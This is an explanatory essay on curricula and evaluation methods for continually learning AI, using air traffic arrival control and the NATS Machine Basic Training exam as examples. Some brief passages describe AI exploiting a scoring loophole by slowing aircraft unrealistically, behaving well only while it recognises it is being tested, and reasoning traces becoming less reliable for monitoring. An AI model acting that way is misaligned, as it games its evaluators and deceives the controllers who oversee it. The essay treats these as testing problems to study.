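Arrival control has the same difficulty as the grid, but it is more severe. A real arrival takes at least half an hour, and the learner can tell little from the points for a landing about which earlier command was right, or whether any was needed. The curriculum avoids this problem by scoring each part separately. A prediction loses marks for the error in its predicted time, and a command is judged by how much it reduces conflicts across all the aircraft. The learner can therefore detect a mistake without waiting for a landing.

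A system could still learn the wrong thing from the overall score. One conflict cancels out a hundred landings, as it should when safety comes first, but there is no penalty for delay. The rules also set no minimum speed, so a system could keep slowing an aircraft until it was flying too slowly for any real one to stay in the air, without losing points. Bieger and Thórisson planned to include delays, fuel and the number of commands in the score for more realistic tests. They also thought that controllers might have to judge the system themselves, because a formula could miss something important.

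### Three ways to divide a task

The curriculum divides arrival control by the decisions it involves, which Bieger and Thórisson call decision-based decomposition. They count almost anything as a decision, including making a prediction or looking up a fact. Some decisions use others. To resolve a conflict, for example, the system has to predict the new arrival times and check them for conflicts, so it can reuse two skills it has already learned. The plan for the full job includes more than a dozen decisions, such as which conflict to deal with first and how to answer a pilot's request to change speed.

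In feature-based decomposition, the system learns to make the whole decision, but the teacher introduces the conditions that affect it in stages. To teach a system to predict arrival times, the teacher could start with calm, dry weather, move on to wind without rain, then rain without wind, and finally both. Bieger and Thórisson expect this to be faster than starting with all the conditions at once. The system can also start work before it has learned every condition. If it can predict arrivals only in calm weather, it can handle those and leave the rest to a controller.

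Functionality-based decomposition divides the job by what the system will do for its users. A first release might only display predicted arrival times on the controller's screen. A second could add warnings about conflicts, and a third could suggest commands. Each release needs some skills from the other two decompositions, but also work unrelated to learning, such as changing the controllers' software.

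This last kind is the most relevant to safety. It lets people see how the system performs at a small job before they give it a bigger one, as *Safe Baby AGI* proposes for AGI as a whole. It only works if adding a skill leaves the old ones intact. Otherwise the controllers could infer little about the new version from their experience with the earlier one.

### No published training results

Bieger and Thórisson apparently never published results from training a system on this curriculum. Their technical report describes ways to measure performance and learning speed on the simplified task but gives no scores. *Task Analysis for Teaching Cumulative Learners* (2018), their conference paper on the method, uses arrival control to show how to plan a curriculum. No later title in Thórisson's list of selected publications, which runs to 2024, mentions such training.

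Part of the reason may be that the systems they most wanted to teach were hard to get working. In the technical report *Requirements for General Intelligence* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2018), they compared several kinds of AI without running them and preferred NARS and AERA. They estimated that a graduate student would need about a year to prepare NARS for the project, even with expert help. They thought AERA would probably take at least two years of work because its original developers had left the university.

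It is therefore unknown whether teaching arrival control in this order would be faster or produce a more reliable system than training on the whole job at once. The Q-learning examples don't answer this question, because a method that helps a program cross a grid may not help a much more complex learner manage the spacing between aircraft.

In *Dynamic Arrival Prioritization With Target Time Management and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Caranti, Ribeiro and Carré (2025) later combined neural networks and reinforcement learning for a similar task, prioritizing arrivals. Those two approaches had come out worst in Bieger and Thórisson's comparison.

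## How to test a system that keeps learning

*Safe Baby AGI* relies on people to let a system grow only as far as they are comfortable with. To do that, they need to know what it has learned, how it will act in situations it has not met yet, and how long those answers will stay true. Most AI tests show only what a system can do when it is tested. In 2016 and 2017, Bieger and his colleagues tried to work out what better tests would have to measure.

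### A theory of tasks

A teacher who wants to give a pupil a slightly harder task needs to know what makes one task harder than another. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, point out that aircraft engineers have this kind of knowledge and AI researchers do not. An engineer who raises the wind speed in a simulation knows what that means for the aircraft, but a researcher who moves a program from one board game to another changes many things at once and can't say how different the two games are.

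Bieger and his colleagues propose a task theory, a common way of describing tasks. It should let a researcher compare tasks, describe them in more or less detail, split them into parts and build new ones. It should also let the researcher estimate the time, energy and other resources a task needs, and measure what makes the task complex, such as how late the feedback comes. The description includes the learner's body but not its mind, to keep the task's difficulty separate from the learner's skill.

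Their example is a 2 kg car on a frictionless surface. It starts at rest, 8 metres from a line that it has to cross within 5 seconds. It has 10 joules of fuel and must have some left at the end. The learner sees the car's position and sets the power, up to 10 watts. The equations of motion show what is possible before any learner has tried:

| Strategy | Time to the line | Fuel used |
|---|---|---|
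| Full power until the fuel runs out | 2.9 s | 10 J |
| Full power for 0.27 s, then coast | 5.0 s | 2.7 J |
| 0.15 watts all the way | 9.9 s | 1.5 J |

The paper gives the figures for full power and for 0.15 watts, and those for the short burst can be calculated from the same equations. Only the burst meets the goal, since full power leaves no fuel and 0.15 watts misses the deadline. A tester can use such figures to judge a learner. A learner that takes 4.5 seconds and uses 6 joules has passed, but it could have arrived just as soon using 3.3 joules. The tester can then add friction or a hill and know exactly what has changed.

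Real tasks have far more variables, and the authors write that a theory of this kind "does not exist yet". Later that year, *FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) presented an early software prototype that could plot the least energy needed for each finishing time and show a learner's attempts against that curve. A simple reinforcement learner made 200 attempts at a car race, and another 200 at a version in which the car also had to operate a plotter at the right spot. A hand-written program did much better than the learner on the plotter task but never improved. The prototype could not predict how an extra goal would change the time and energy required, which is the sort of prediction a theory should make possible.

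Bieger's colleagues continued the work on tasks without him. In a master's thesis supervised by Thórisson, Belenchia (2021) was still aiming to outline a theory of tasks, this time based on cause and effect. Thórisson's publication list has three more papers on tasks and test environments from 2020 and 2021, none of them co-written by Bieger.

### What a single score misses

Suppose two systems both score 70% on an exam, but one scored 30% last week and the other has scored 70% for a year. Anyone deciding how much freedom to give them should treat them very differently, but the latest score alone doesn't show the difference. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues found it surprising that research on testing general-purpose systems had tended to ignore adaptation, since these systems have to adapt to be general.

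Bieger and his colleagues give three reasons for testing a system that keeps learning: to find out whether it will do a job well enough, to find its strengths and weaknesses, and to learn to predict it well enough to trust it. Trust is the hardest to establish, because a general system will end up in situations that its testers did not foresee. They therefore want to measure several things besides the final score.

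Performance is how well a system does a task with its current knowledge. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and can combine accuracy with speed and energy use.

Transfer is the effect of learning one task on another. They define several versions of it, and the most useful one for a teacher is probably composite time transfer, which counts all the training time:

composite time = time spent on task X + time then needed to reach the target level on task Y

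Say a system needs 100 hours to learn Y alone, but only 60 more if it first spends 20 hours on X. The composite time is 80 hours, so learning X first saves 20. If Y still took 90 hours after X, the practice would have helped a little, but the total would be 110 hours and the teacher should have skipped it. Someone could test each stage of the arrival control curriculum by training one copy of a program with that stage and another without it.

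Transfer also works backwards, so learning Y can improve or damage what the system knew about X. In catastrophic forgetting, a system loses an old skill almost entirely when it learns a new one. A tester who checks only the latest skill won't notice the loss.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions differ from those in training. A tester can add noise to the sensors, introduce distractions or disable a component, and plot how quickly the score falls. Ideally, the system notices that something is wrong and asks for help or returns to a safer situation. If the score suddenly drops to zero, somebody has to look at what the system did, because the graph doesn't show whether it was behaving erratically or had sensibly stopped and called a person.

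Several of these measurements need a task theory that does not exist yet. To measure how far a skill generalizes, a tester has to know how different the new task is from the training task, and Bieger and colleagues leave measuring that difference to "some yet-to-be-invented task theory". To average learning speed over many tasks, the tester has to correct for their size and complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that either.

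Testing has since grown into a large field but has adopted little of this programme. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 125 papers. They sort what evaluations measure into performance, fairness, safety, robustness and reliability, cost, and other features of behaviour, with no separate category for how a system learns.

### Four probes of understanding

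Nobody can test a system in every situation, so Bieger and his colleagues wanted to test whether it understands what it is dealing with, meaning that it has an accurate model of a thing's parts and how they affect one another. Bieger and Thórisson (2017) describe four probes in *Evaluating Understanding* and illustrate them with electronic circuits. An AND gate is on when both its inputs are on, an OR gate is on when at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input.

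| Probe | A question about circuits | How a system might pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | An AND gate is on. What were its inputs? | It has seen that the two things go together |
| Achieve goals | Turn on one output within 10 seconds while keeping another off | It has memorized a sequence that works |
| Explain | Input A has been on all day and B has just come on. Why did the AND gate switch on? | It repeats an explanation it was given |
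| Recreate | Build an OR gate from one AND gate and three NOT gates | It copies a stored design |

They recommend using all four, because a system without understanding is unlikely to pass every one. A failure is also hard to interpret. The system may have a good model of the circuit but be unable to reason backwards from effects to causes, or to put its answer into a form people can read. It may also not be trying, like the child Bieger and colleagues imagine, who is left alone with a multiple-choice test and ticks the boxes that make the nicest pattern.

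In 2016 Bieger and Thórisson thought explanation might be the most difficult thing to measure, because most systems gave none. Chatbots now explain almost anything on request, but an explanation may have come from the model's training data. Two of Bieger and Thórisson's suggestions still seem good. One is to keep asking for more detail. If the system says a picture shows a dog because it has ears, the tester can ask why it identified those as ears. The other is to test the system on a new situation, such as playing tennis in microgravity.

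The probes are much less convincing when they test values. Bieger and colleagues require a general AI to "adapt its behavior but not the core of its values" in new situations. For example, a care robot that moves from a hospital to a private home should learn new routines but still avoid hurting its patients. Bieger and colleagues argue that people who know a system understands their values can be relatively confident that it will take the right things into account.

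Understanding a value does not mean holding it. A con artist, for example, has to understand honesty quite well. A system could likewise predict what people will object to and explain why, yet still not care. The pressure tests proposed for experience-based AI are more relevant, but a system that recognizes a test can behave well until it is over. A tester also has to know when a baby AGI's values should have settled, and Bieger and his colleagues offer no way to measure this.

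### Learning that builds up

A test result stays useful for longer if later lessons don't damage the tested skill. Cumulative learning is supposed to ensure this. Bieger and Thórisson break it down into five abilities: learning several tasks, learning from experience as it arrives, continuing to learn throughout the system's working life, using old knowledge to learn new things, and learning from very few examples.

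*Cumulative Learning* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2019) puts more weight on how the knowledge fits together. It defines cumulative learning roughly as using a unified body of knowledge to keep integrating new information, from many contexts, into that same body. The learner has to do this even when the new information contradicts what it already believes. It must therefore be able to replace knowledge that turns out to be wrong, and because its memory is limited, it must sometimes drop what is least useful.

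A system that keeps learning would be easier to trust in one way, but harder to test because it has no separate training phase after which it could naturally be certified. Real-world tasks also lack clear boundaries. Thórisson and colleagues ask whether playing tennis against Roger Federer is a different task from playing against Rafael Nadal. If testers can't tell when a learner has started a new task, they can't schedule a test for each one.

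### What air traffic control requires

Human controllers keep learning too, and some of their rules change from day to day. People trust them because of certification, regular evaluation, retraining, limits on working hours, and colleagues who notice when something is off. Bieger and Thórisson asked what an AI would need in order to earn a place beside them. They arrived at 19 requirements under four headings:

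| Heading | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Learning paradigms | Learn from examples with answers, from data without answers, from rewards, and from teaching |
| Cumulative learning | Have the five abilities described above |
| Flexibility | Let users switch off individual skills; recognize its own limits; cope with unfamiliar conditions; adjust when someone changes a rule; gain new functions through training alone; act in time; handle a varying number of aircraft |
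| Understandability | Express what it has learned in readable form; let people trace its decisions; keep its functions small enough to verify |

The requirement to switch off individual skills comes from the expectation that air traffic control will be automated gradually. Controllers have spent about a century refining methods that almost never let aircraft collide, and they will not hand their work over to one large system all at once. Better average results would not persuade them, because the system may still fail in ways that nobody can predict. If it takes over one small task at a time, a controller can watch each new function and turn it off without losing the rest.

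Bieger and Thórisson then judged eight approaches against the list. They gave a full mark where a design met a requirement with little or no change, and a half mark where someone might be able to build a version that did. Neural networks got a full mark for learning from examples and half marks for learning from rewards, from teaching and on several tasks, but failed "virtually every" requirement. NARS and AERA met nearly all the requirements, and were the only two to get any marks for lifelong learning, coping with change, gaining functions through training alone, and handling time.

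These marks were opinions about designs, and Thórisson had helped to build AERA. But the reasons given for them are specific enough to check, and a good deal of evidence about neural networks has accumulated since.

### Neural networks since 2018

Bieger and Thórisson wrote that neural networks had to go over large data sets many times, so learning from a single example as it arrived was "out of the question". But once trained, a large language model, which is a neural network, can now pick up a new task from one or two examples in a prompt. The same model can handle many tasks and accept inputs of varying length. An operator can also give it a new rule, such as a larger minimum distance between aircraft, in one sentence, although it may not follow the rule every time.

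Their judgment about lasting learning has held up better. Developers usually leave a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, unchanged after release. The model loses what it picks up from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless other software saves that information and supplies it again.

Changing the weights brings back the problem of forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts by adjusting all its weights, and its score on a separate set of questions fell by 89%. The score fell by only 11% when they changed just the few parts of the model's memory most relevant to the new facts, and the model learned just as much. An ordinary way of teaching a neural network can therefore cause a lot of forgetting, but that much is not inevitable.

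Understandability has improved only partly. Many models now write out their reasoning in plain language, which a controller can read, but AISI's monitoring findings suggest that people will be able to rely on this less as models improve. Engineers still can't read a model's weights as a set of rules and check them one by one.

The 2018 marks were a poor guide to which approach would become capable. Neural networks scored badly, but the leading AI systems now use them. The list of properties has held up better, because a very capable system can still lack the properties that would let a controller trust it.

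### Machine Basic Training

NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in the UK, has begun to examine AI agents much as it examines trainees. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, describe Machine Basic Training, an assessment based on the five-month course for new NATS trainees. They developed it with controllers and instructors over a year of workshops.

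The agents practise on about 30 simulated exercises of increasing difficulty in a fictional piece of airspace. The exam has three half-hour exercises that the agents have not seen. An instructor watches each run and writes a report on safety, controlling, planning and coordination (handing aircraft over to neighbouring sectors as agreed). A certified assessor then reads the reports and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. An agent passes only if all four are. The human course also covers communication and human factors, which the machine version leaves out.

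To check the grading, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some performed by trainees and others by machines. Their scores had an average rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean that they ranked the runs identically. This is far better than chance, but instructors could still disagree about a particular run. They agreed about as closely on the machines' runs as on the trainees' runs.

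Two prototype agents took the exam. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon uses an optimization algorithm to search for safe and efficient flight paths. Hawk took the exam again seven months later. The table shows which competencies the assessor found satisfactory:

| Exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
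| Falcon, first attempt (January 2025) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, first attempt (January 2025) | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, second attempt (August 2025) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The safety grades show why Carvell and colleagues wanted human examiners. The rules require aircraft to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and the assessor reported no breach by either agent. An automatic score that counted only breaches would have given both full marks. But the course teaches controllers to leave aircraft on paths that stay safe even without further instructions. The assessor noted six occasions when Hawk failed to do this, and one unsafe instruction.

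Passing the exam would not qualify an agent to control real traffic, because the exam covers the basics that trainees learn first and the simulator is still being assessed. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence they would need to validate the simulator and state that they do not yet claim to have it. The project also plans a shadow trial, in which agents would work from live traffic data without controlling the aircraft.

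Neither agent is the kind of learner that Bieger had in mind. Hawk improved because its developers read the assessor's comments and rewrote its rules. It then stayed the same until they changed it again, so the August grades apply to a fixed program. If a system kept learning while in use, examiners would have to repeat the exam at intervals, including the parts it had already passed, and nobody has worked out how long a pass should remain valid.
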